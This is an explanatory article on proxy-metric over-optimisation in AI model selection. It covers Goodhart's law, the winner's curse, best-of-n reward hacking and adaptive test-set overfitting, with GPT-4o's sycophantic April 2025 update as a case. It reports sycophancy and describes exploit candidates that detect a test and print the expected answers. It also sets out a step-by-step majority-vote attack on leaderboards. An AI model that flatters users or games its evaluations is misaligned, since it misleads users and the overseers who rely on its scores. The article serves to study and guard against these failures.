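# Over-optimisation of Proxy Metrics in Iterative Model Selection

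## What it means to select models by a stand-in measure

Developers of AI systems usually build many versions of a model and then choose among them. The quality they want, called the target quality, is often expensive or impossible to measure directly, so they choose by a proxy metric, a score that stands in for it. The candidates they choose among may be whole models, training recipes, programs or single answers. Over-optimisation means selecting or training on a proxy metric past the point where the target quality stops improving or begins to fall. Economists and social scientists knew the general problem long before it arose in AI, mostly as Goodhart's law.

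OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a well-documented commercial case. The company was improving GPT-4o, then the default model for users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on 25 April. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery, and the company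 began a full rollback on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's pre-launch tests had generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy, which means pleasing the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. Training had also included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each beneficial when tested alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. There is less evidence about how many users were dissatisfied than about how the selection went wrong. It consists of complaints from vocal users, and neither account gives a measured fall in satisfaction across all users.

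Developers rely on proxies largely because live experiments are hard to run. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) notes that these experiments can need millions of users to detect small effects, can take weeks, and may give some of those users a worse product in the meantime. Developers therefore use quick offline scores to eliminate most candidates and run live tests only on the few that remain.

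A proxy can serve well in this role. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that used a language model to check the explanations accompanying its viewing recommendations. The service treated good marks from this judge as necessary but not sufficient for users to benefit, and ran a separate five-week test on tens of millions of members. Viewing shifted towards titles new to the member by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member successfully played something rose by 0.3%. The comparison group saw no explanations, so the result supports showing explanations that pass the judge. The test did not measure whether higher marks would bring more benefit, which is what matters once a developer starts selecting for them.

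### The selection loop

Developers produce candidate models, score them, keep the highest-scoring ones, vary those and repeat. Selection pressure is how strongly this procedure favours high scores. It rises, for instance, when more candidates compete for each place.

Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, runs a minimal version of this loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, for example by changing the architecture or the batch size. The program trains the model for exactly five minutes, then measures how well it predicts the text in a validation set, a set of examples that developers use to compare candidates. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved and reverts it otherwise. The next experiment starts from the resulting code. *karpathy/autoresearch*, an explainer on the project, puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour,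 or roughly 100 overnight.

Much of autoresearch is hyperparameter choice, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. A person can also run this search by hand. In checkpoint choice, the developer saves copies of one model at different points in its training and keeps the copy with the best validation score, which is not always the last. Best-of-n goes through the loop only once. The model generates n answers to a question, a scorer ranks them, and the system returns the top one.

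Evolutionary search uses a score, called the fitness function, to choose which candidates in a population survive. It then alters or recombines the survivors to make the next generation. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes autoresearch in these terms, with the validation score as the fitness function.

Reinforcement learning fits the loop less obviously, because the developer does not keep a single winning response. OpenAI says that in its own training, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and an update makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely. Each update is a mild selection among responses, and training repeats it many times. The rating often comes from a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes such a system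 as maximising a model of human judgement in place of the judgement itself.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The problem is best known as Goodhart's law, after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun setting targets for a monetary aggregate, one of several measures of the amount of money in the economy, to lower inflation. Each bank tended to pick the aggregate with the most stable past relationship to nominal incomes, and by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the chosen aggregates. Goodhart remarked that any regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation. Part of the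 decline may have happened without any pressure, because picking the relationship with the best record partly selects for luck. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point, arguably earlier: the more people base social decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the process it monitors. The version most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

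Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They write G for the goal and M for the metric, and begin with a decision-maker who sees only M and accepts every option for which M is above some threshold.

Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable for any inexact metric. In their simple model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has a lot of noise in its favour, so its G tends to fall short of its M. If a team tests twenty equally good checkpoints on a few hundred questions, one will probably come out ahead by luck. The effect is fairly benign in this model, because a higher M still goes with a higher expected G.

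Selection can also push candidates into a range where the metric's earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds, which is called extremal Goodhart. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models, can have a similar limit. If 3% of the answers in its key are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 97%. Selecting for scores above 97% favours models that reproduce the key's mistakes.

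The harm from selecting models by a proxy depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that as extreme gaps between proxy and goal become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal can fall towards zero under strong selection, which makes further optimisation useless. In worse cases the correlation turns negative, and raising the proxy lowers the expected value of the goal.

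Unlike the previous two mechanisms, causal Goodhart requires the developer to change a candidate in a way that alters the relationship between metric and goal. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales might predict births a year or so later, although a government that restricted ring sales would not thereby reduce births. In model selection, suppose that scores on a mathematics benchmark have tracked general mathematical ability across a company's past models. The company then adds thousands of practice problems in the benchmark's format to its training data. The score rises, but much of the rise comes from familiarity with the format, so the old correlation is no longer a reliable guide to the new model's ability.

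The adversarial variant involves other people with their own goals. If a buyer announces that it will purchase whichever model tops a particular benchmark, suppliers have a reason to tune their models to that benchmark. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse a related problem, in which people can alter a prediction formula's input data at a known cost. A formula fitted to unmanipulated past data will then be biased. For certain forms of cost, they derive a remedy, which is to judge each candidate formula on the data as people would have manipulated them in response to that formula.

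*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends that developers validate any proxy under the selection pressure it will guide, because a positive correlation between proxy and target under ordinary conditions does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It also cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce target performance.

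### What a score is made of

For someone trying to interpret a high score, a simpler division is often more useful than the four variants, because it predicts what will happen when the developer tests the model again:

score = target quality + systematic error of the measure + chance error from the examples drawn

For this sum to make sense, target quality has to be on the same scale as the score, so we define it as the score a perfect measure would give. Systematic error is the gap between the score and target quality that would remain if the developer averaged over unlimited examples of the same kind, marked in the same way. For example, a grader that gives extra marks for flattery will overrate a flattering model on any set of prompts where flattery is possible. Chance error comes from the particular examples used, such as a set that happens to contain more questions than usual that the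 model can answer. It averages out to zero over many fresh sets.

An error that all candidates share does not affect which one is selected. If a grader adds five points to every score, the ranking stays the same. Only differences in error between candidates can change the winner. In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional model, noise is the difference between the metric and the goal, so it can include either kind of error. A grader's preference for long answers might look like noise relative to quality, but it would recur on every new test.

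The winner's curse is the tendency of the top candidate's score to overstate its quality. Chance error and a single round of selection are enough to produce it, because the highest scores tend to include errors in the candidate's favour. The selected candidate may still be a good choice even though its score is too high.

Test-set overfitting also comes from chance error, but here the developer repeatedly uses the same examples. Suppose all 100 overnight experiments in autoresearch use the same validation text. An edit that happens to suit only that text will be kept alongside edits that help in general, and later edits will build on it. By morning the candidate fits the peculiarities of the validation text, so some of its advantage there will not carry over to other text of the same kind.

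Over-optimisation, by contrast, is defined by target quality stalling or declining under further selection or training. After a loop runs out of real improvements, chance error alone can keep raising its score for a while. But if the score also keeps rising on fresh examples of the same kind while target quality does not, the increase must come from systematic error, meaning that the measure gives higher scores for something other than target quality.

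To tell these apart, developers need a held-out test, meaning examples or a measure they did not use to produce or choose the candidates. The simplest kind is a set of new examples drawn and marked the same way as the old ones. The invented figures below show what such a test can reveal.

| | Target quality | Systematic error | Chance error, first test | First score | Chance error, fresh test | Fresh score |
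|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | +8 | +3 | 81 | −1 | 77 |
| Model B | 74 | +1 | −1 | 74 | +1 | 76 |

Model A wins the first test by seven points. Its score drops by four on the fresh test because luck had inflated the first result. The new examples had no influence on the choice of model, so there is no reason to expect Model A to be lucky on them too. Its systematic error remains, because it comes from how the measure scores this particular model, and new examples of the same kind do not change that. Model A still wins, although it is the worse model by four points. More examples would not help, because with an endless supply A would settle at 78 and B at 75.

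*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes a static benchmark as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, and argues that a high score on it cannot show how a model will perform when the distribution shifts. Another test of the same kind uses a new sample but keeps the same distribution and scoring method.

OpenAI's A/B test of HH had this weakness. It brought in new users and conversations, but its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had already used such ratings as a reward signal in training. If users tend to approve of flattery, that tendency affects both training and testing, and recruiting more users would only have confirmed it. The warning came from a different kind of measure, the judgement of expert testers. That judgement was also imperfect. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were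 more concerned about the change in tone and style. The rollback did not fully remove the fault either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version released in late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was among the updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

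## What one round of picking the top score does

Suppose a team builds several candidate models, tests each once and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the team never trains on the score or reuses the test set, the winner's score will usually be too high. Whether the winner is still a good choice depends on what the errors in the score are like at the top of the ranking.

### The winner's curse

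Write a candidate's score as

S = Q + E

where Q is its quality and E is the error in its score, whatever the source. Assume that Q and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The score is then right on average, because errors in either direction cancel out across all candidates.

They do not cancel out among the high scorers. A high score needs a high Q, a high E or some of both, and for normal variables the expected split is a fixed proportion:

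expected quality of a candidate with score S = h × S, where h = variance of Q ÷ (variance of Q + variance of E)

If the two variances are equal, h is one half, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected error of 2. The same is true if that candidate is the winner, because the team chose the winner by score alone. Once we know its score, learning that it beat the others doesn't change our estimate of its quality.

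We can now calculate the average winning score from the average highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is half the average gap between the highest and lowest draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates, and it comes to 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. For larger samples, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 3.2 for 1,000 draws and 3.9 for 10,000. If Q and E each have a variance of 1, S has a variance of 2, so we multiply these figures by √2 to get the winner's score.

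| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality of the best candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In the table, the winner's quality rises as the team tests more candidates, but only half as much as its score. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 1.90 to the winning score and 0.95 to the winner's quality. The selection gap, the difference in quality between the winner and the best candidate available, also widens from about 0.73 to 1.13. No other rule that uses only these scores would do better on average, so the team is right to pick the top scorer, but it would be wrong to expect quality as high as the score.

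Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a client who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the idea to Harrison and March, who wrote about "post-decision surprise" in 1984, and calls it a form of regression to the mean.

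The curse weakens when the alternatives differ more, because the best one then often gets the top score. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the article. The original simulation contained an error and gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for values one standard deviation apart. For model developers, the curse is therefore worst late in a project, when the remaining candidates are so close that the test can barely separate them.

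A team can suffer from the winner's curse even with a single candidate, if it accepts a change only when the measured effect is positive. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by an amount e, on a test whose noise has a standard deviation of e. About one time in six, the noise outweighs the harm and the team accepts the change. In those cases the noise averages 1.53e, so the change appears to improve the model by about half of e. A process that mostly proposes harmful changes will therefore accept some of them and record them as improvements.

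The team can also correct the winner's score by multiplying it by h. In practice, it has to estimate h from how much the candidates' scores vary and how noisy the test is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the Statistical Modeling blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that pulls each estimate towards the group average in this way. If every score is equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's estimate but doesn't change the ranking. If the team tested some candidates on fewer examples, their scores shrink further and a different candidate may rank first.

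### When a larger pool produces a worse winner

In the model so far, quality never falls as the pool grows, but a small change to the model can make it fall. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, for example a program that detects the test and prints the expected answers. An exploit always gets the top score, and its quality is −5. All other candidates behave as before.

The chance that a pool of n candidates contains no exploit is 0.999^n. In that case the team gets the best ordinary candidate, and otherwise it gets an exploit:

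expected quality = 0.999^n × (quality of the ordinary winner) + (1 − 0.999^n) × (−5)

| Candidates | Chance of an exploit in the pool | Expected quality if there is none | Expected quality overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | −5.0 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.27, with a pool of roughly 40 candidates. With about 350, picking the top score does no better than picking at random. The winning score keeps rising as the pool grows, so the team can't detect the decline from the scores alone.

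The overall correlation between score and quality would not give much warning either. It is 0.71 without exploits and falls only to 0.65 if exploits score 10, well above what an ordinary candidate is likely to reach. A team that carefully measured the true quality of 200 random candidates would have an 82% chance of finding no exploit among them.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n can return only answers the model produced. Whether it finds a rare exploit therefore depends on how often the model produces that exploit and how many answers it draws. An exploit that turns up once in a million answers hardly matters at n = 100, but it matters a great deal to a service that draws millions of answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

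An exploit of the scoring method is a systematic error, so new test examples would not help. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar failure for a model that predicts the outcomes of different treatments. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the analysts split their sample as a safeguard. Yet the treatment the model ranks highest has a predicted outcome about as good as the best any treatment could achieve, and a true outcome of zero. The model is accurate across the range of treatments as a whole but badly wrong at the end that the optimisation picks.

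### Why the tail matters more than the average

The exploit is a crude example of a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Tails matter because they affect how strongly a very high score favours better candidates. If two candidates have the same high score and one's quality is one unit higher, its error must be one unit smaller. The more common the smaller error is relative to the larger one, the more strongly the score favours the better candidate.

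Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 4 is about 90 times as likely as an error of 5, and the ratio grows as the errors get larger. A high score is then strong evidence of quality, because an error large enough to explain it almost never happens. Under a Laplace distribution, whose tail falls exponentially, the ratio stays fixed, at about 2.7 if the scale is 1. Under a power law, it shrinks towards 1. If the likelihood of an error falls with its size to the power 3.5, an error of 4 is about 2.2 times as likely as an error of 5, but an error of 99 is only 1.04 times as likely as one of 100, so at scores that high a unit of real quality makes almost no difference to which candidate is picked.

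The largest errors also grow faster than the highest quality as the pool gets bigger. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) shows that the typical maximum of K draws from a Pareto distribution, a standard power law, grows in proportion to K^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 3, going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies the typical maximum by about 4.6, compared with about 1.5 for a normal distribution. If quality is normal and error has a Pareto tail, almost all of the winner's score in a large enough pool will come from error.

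El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into theorems. They use the same sum, with a measure equal to a goal plus an independent discrepancy, and study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring fraction of candidates as selection gets stricter. If the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but so slowly that it rarely matters. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the correlation reaches zero and the expected goal levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. In the strong version, the goal again has an upper limit but the discrepancy follows a power law, and the expected goal rises at first, then drops back to its value with no selection. During that drop, the correlation among the top candidates can get as low as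 about −0.5.

The goal's tail also matters. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang modelled both the goal and the measure's error with power laws, the outcome depended on which had the heavier tail. When the goal's tail was heavier, the correlation between measure and goal among the top candidates approached 1, and harder selection made the measure more reliable.

They also offer a rough guide to how selective it is safe to be. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, keeping less than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Applying these limits widely would be a mistake, because they come from the case of a capped goal and a power-law discrepancy, and the theorem behind them holds for very small discrepancies, which a correlation of 0.9 does not imply. When both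 quantities followed power laws, with a discrepancy 1/256 as large as the spread of the goal, selection became harmful only at around the top four-millionth of candidates. Still, the guide shows that a correlation of 0.9 gives little assurance that keeping one candidate in a thousand is safe.

All of these results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without this assumption, the expected goal can fall without limit as selection gets stronger, even if the discrepancy averages zero at every value of the goal. This can happen when the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed discrepancies, because strong selection then tends to pick them.

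El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation gives a milder example. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how far users' stated preferences would drift towards what the algorithm had already shown them. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best available version. They do not regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that an ordinary mistake in one parameter can produce the failure without a cheating candidate or an assumed power law.

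### Reading best-of-n from a single curve

Distributions of error are hard to observe, so a developer may prefer to ask a more direct question about how good the candidates are at each position in the ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build on an identity that answers it for best-of-n. Let u be a candidate's position by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average quality of candidates at that position. The expected quality of the winner among n candidates is then

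V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

We weight the average quality at each position by the chance that the winner comes from there, then add up the results. A candidate at position u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability u^(n−1). The factor n is there because any of the n candidates could win. Every position has equal weight when n = 1, but by n = 64 about half the weight lies in the top 1% of scores.

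The following results hold whether the errors are normal or heavy-tailed. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them changes nothing. Best-of-n can get worse with more draws only if Q(u) falls somewhere. If Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does too. An extra draw changes the result only if it beats the current best, so the part of the ranking that affects the result moves steadily up as n grows.

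Gui and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a small pool. A defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can shift V(n) by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n times the full range of quality. If the bad candidates are the top thousandth, as in the exploit example, the bound for ten draws is about 1% of the range, so ten draws reveal almost nothing about them. Even if V(n) rises all the way up to the size of the pool, it may therefore stop rising at larger n.

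Gui and colleagues find that when quality has an upper limit and the error is independent of quality, the result again depends on the tails of the error distribution. With normal errors, best-of-n approaches the highest possible quality. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually falls back to the average quality of a random candidate. They then drop the independence assumption and find that best-of-n can do worse than random choice, even with normal errors, if the errors have a larger spread for low-quality candidates.

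The simulations used up to 512 draws, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting. In the main group of 54 settings, 24 showed a clear downturn, 20 kept improving, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive. Four families of heavy-tailed error produced downturns at every level of correlation tested. A fifth family, with tails only slightly heavier than normal, produced none, although the theory predicts a downturn eventually. In the tests where lower-quality candidates had noisier scores, one failing setting still had a ranking accuracy of 0.828.

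Results on real reward models are less alarming. Gui and colleagues took public data with 32 answers per prompt and examined 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks. For each combination they computed a tail calibration statistic, which is the average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of answers minus the average correctness of all answers. It was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs. In those six, the top-scoring answers were worse on average than a random pick. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two draws and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others reduced correctness from the second draw onwards, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

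One more failure appeared in a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem. When a reward model called Tulu scored the answers without the questions, the correctness of the top-scoring answer peaked at four draws and was six points lower at 256. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format left no statistically clear decline. The unusual input format may therefore have caused the failure, so the result is weak evidence of how the reward model behaves in normal use.

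Gui and colleagues used half of each data set to choose a cap on the number of draws and the other half to check whether the cap helped. Tail calibration, which looks only at the top of the ranking, predicted where the cap would help with an area under the curve of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Plain ranking accuracy, which measures how well the reward model places correct answers above incorrect ones across the whole ranking, scored 0.972. The difference was too small to show that either predictor was better, although a statistic that looks only at the top should predict trouble better than one that averages over everything. Only nine of the 130 half-data-sets had a cap with a clear benefit, so any comparison rests on few cases. The cap raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six flagged combinations and by less than one point across all 65.

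Tail calibration is therefore most useful for setting a limit on the number of draws once a team suspects a problem. It requires answers whose correctness is known, and it cannot show that any number of draws larger than the pool is safe. Ranking accuracy is a reasonable first check for current reward models, although it would miss the failure in some of the simulated cases.

### The contest between right and wrong answers

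When every answer is either right or wrong, it is simpler to see when more draws start to hurt. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that n attempts include at least one correct answer is roughly 1 − e^(−np), which soon approaches certainty as n grows. But best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) therefore treats selection as a contest between the upper tails of the correct and incorrect answers' scores.

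Suppose that both groups have normal scores. With only two draws, the average scores decide whether selection helps. With many draws the spread takes over, because the highest score in a group is roughly its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. The two maxima draw level at about

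n* = exp( (difference in means)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

This number is very sensitive to its inputs. If the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and those of incorrect answers 1.5, n* is about 3,000 when the means are two units apart, but only 7 when they are one unit apart. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover scale, not the exact best number of draws. The formula also leaves out how many of the answers are correct.

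Normal errors looked safe earlier because that result assumed errors have the same spread for every candidate. Here the incorrect answers have noisier scores, so normal scores can cause this failure. Gui and colleagues identified the same exception.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on problems from mathematics, formal proof and programming, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a generating model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but incorrect answers had a larger spread of scores, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually decline as more answers are drawn. Yet average accuracy kept rising for all four reward models with full tabulated results. With the strongest, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 draws to 39.5% at 8,192. For many problems, the decline must therefore begin only after more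 draws than a developer would pay for.

On the problems that did show reward hacking, accuracy with the same model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Part of that drop comes from selecting the problems by their outcome. Also, when 8,192 answers are drawn from a pool of 10,000, the pool's top-scoring answer appears in more than half of such samples, so one wrong answer with an extremely high score can determine the result for a whole problem.

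They also propose a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. It fits two normal curves to the scores, assumes that the group with the higher mean is the correct one, estimates n* and stops drawing once it reaches that number. On the problems with reward hacking, the rule raised the Skywork model's final accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%. Over all problems, it left accuracy almost unchanged, at 39.4%, and used 28% less computation. But its assumption about which group is correct failed in about 11% of cases. The shape of the scores alone cannot show whether the top answers are right, and in Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of how far the top scores spread out predicted failures worse than guessing.

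### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

A developer who has some better measure of quality can skip the theory and measure V(n) directly. The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times for each n and average the results, but this wastes most of the answers. *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, describes a cheaper way. OpenAI draws one pool of N answers, sorts them by the proxy score and considers every possible subset of size n at once. The answer at position i, counting from the bottom, wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

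C(i−1, n−1) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for best-of-n is the average of the better quality measure over the pool, with these shares as weights. With four answers and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. The same pool then serves for n = 3 and n = 4 with different weights.

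This is the finite version of the identity that Gui and colleagues use, and it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. That helps in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) applies the estimator to pools of 8,192 responses per prompt, and its plots for four prompts show that the scores standing in for true quality depart from a normal distribution, especially in the tails. The estimate becomes fragile as n approaches N, because almost all of the weight then falls on a few top-scoring answers.

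The result also depends on which better measure is used. For WebGPT, OpenAI used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, to judge the answers that the first one chose. Its estimates closely matched human preferences up to n = 64. OpenAI expected them to be too optimistic for large enough n, since the second reward model may also overrate answers that the first overrates.

To compare best-of-n with other methods, developers need a common scale for how much optimisation each applies. They often use KL divergence, which measures how far an optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is at most

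log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, so that the unit is the nat. The formula comes from the same weights as before. By position in the ranking, the original answers are spread evenly and the winner has density n · u^(n−1). KL divergence is the winner's average value of the logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n.

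In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound. It is exact when no single answer has a noticeable probability, but otherwise it can be far too high. For example, if a model gives each of two answers half the time, selection can at most make it always give the same one, so the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100.

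The bound grows slowly, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 3.2 at n = 64 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. But a small divergence does not guarantee quality. In the exploit example, a divergence of at most 5.9 nats is enough to lower expected quality from about 0, for a single random draw, to −2.3. OpenAI says in its account of the method that best-of-n is suitable only for a small amount of optimisation. On tasks such as summarisation, its reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true performance began to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per answer to reach that divergence.

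## Using the same test set again and again

A good test set takes time and money to build, so developers usually reuse it. This reuse is adaptive when the scores of earlier models influence later models, and the resulting overfitting to the test set is called adaptive overfitting. It can be far worse than the winner's curse from comparing the same number of models in a single round.

### What feedback changes

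Suppose a team chooses k models before it sees any scores, then tests them all on n examples. A score is off by ε if it differs by that much from the accuracy the model would have on unlimited examples of the same kind. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error larger than ε to 2 · exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k models has such an error is at most k times as large, a step known as the union bound:

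chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(40k) ÷ (2n) )

With 5,000 examples, ε is 1.9 percentage points for one model, 3.3 points for 1,000 models and 4.2 points for a million. It grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k appears only inside a logarithm.

This calculation fails once scores influence the choice of models, because it then has to cover every model the team might have submitted if the scores had been different. Suppose the team learns only whether each submission scored above 50%. The second model can then be one of two, the third one of four, and the model built after 1,000 results one of 2^1000. Putting that number into the formula gives an upper limit of 26 points on the error. The actual error may be smaller, but a simple attack shows that it can grow this fast.

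### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competitions of the kind hosted by the company Kaggle. Participants receive test examples without the correct labels and submit a list of predicted labels. A public leaderboard shows how well each list did on part of the test set, and the organiser uses the rest for the final ranking. For a test with two possible labels, the attack needs no model at all:

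1. Submit k lists of random labels and note their scores.
2. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
3. For each example, take the label that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

With 5,000 examples, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. The lists that score above 50% do so by luck and beat it by about 0.56 points on average, so each has a 50.56% chance of being right about any given example. One such list is nearly worthless, but if 500 of 1,000 lists survive, the expected number of correct votes on each example is 252.8, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. As long as the gain over 50% is small, it is roughly 0.23 × √(k/n), where k is the number of lists tried and n is the number of examples. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack achieves a gain proportional to √(k/n) with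 probability two-thirds.

The same calculation gives the figures below for 5,000 examples. True accuracy is 50% in every case.

| Random lists | Error limit for models fixed in advance | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 points | 51.8% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 52.3% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 3.6 points | 52.7% | 79% |

All the random lists stay within the limit, because the attacker could have written them before seeing any scores. Only the final list uses feedback, so a single adaptive step is enough to break the guarantee.

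Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, of which the public leaderboard used 4,000. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000. The attacker did not need to know which labels were public. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but this did not stop the attack, which works as long as scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

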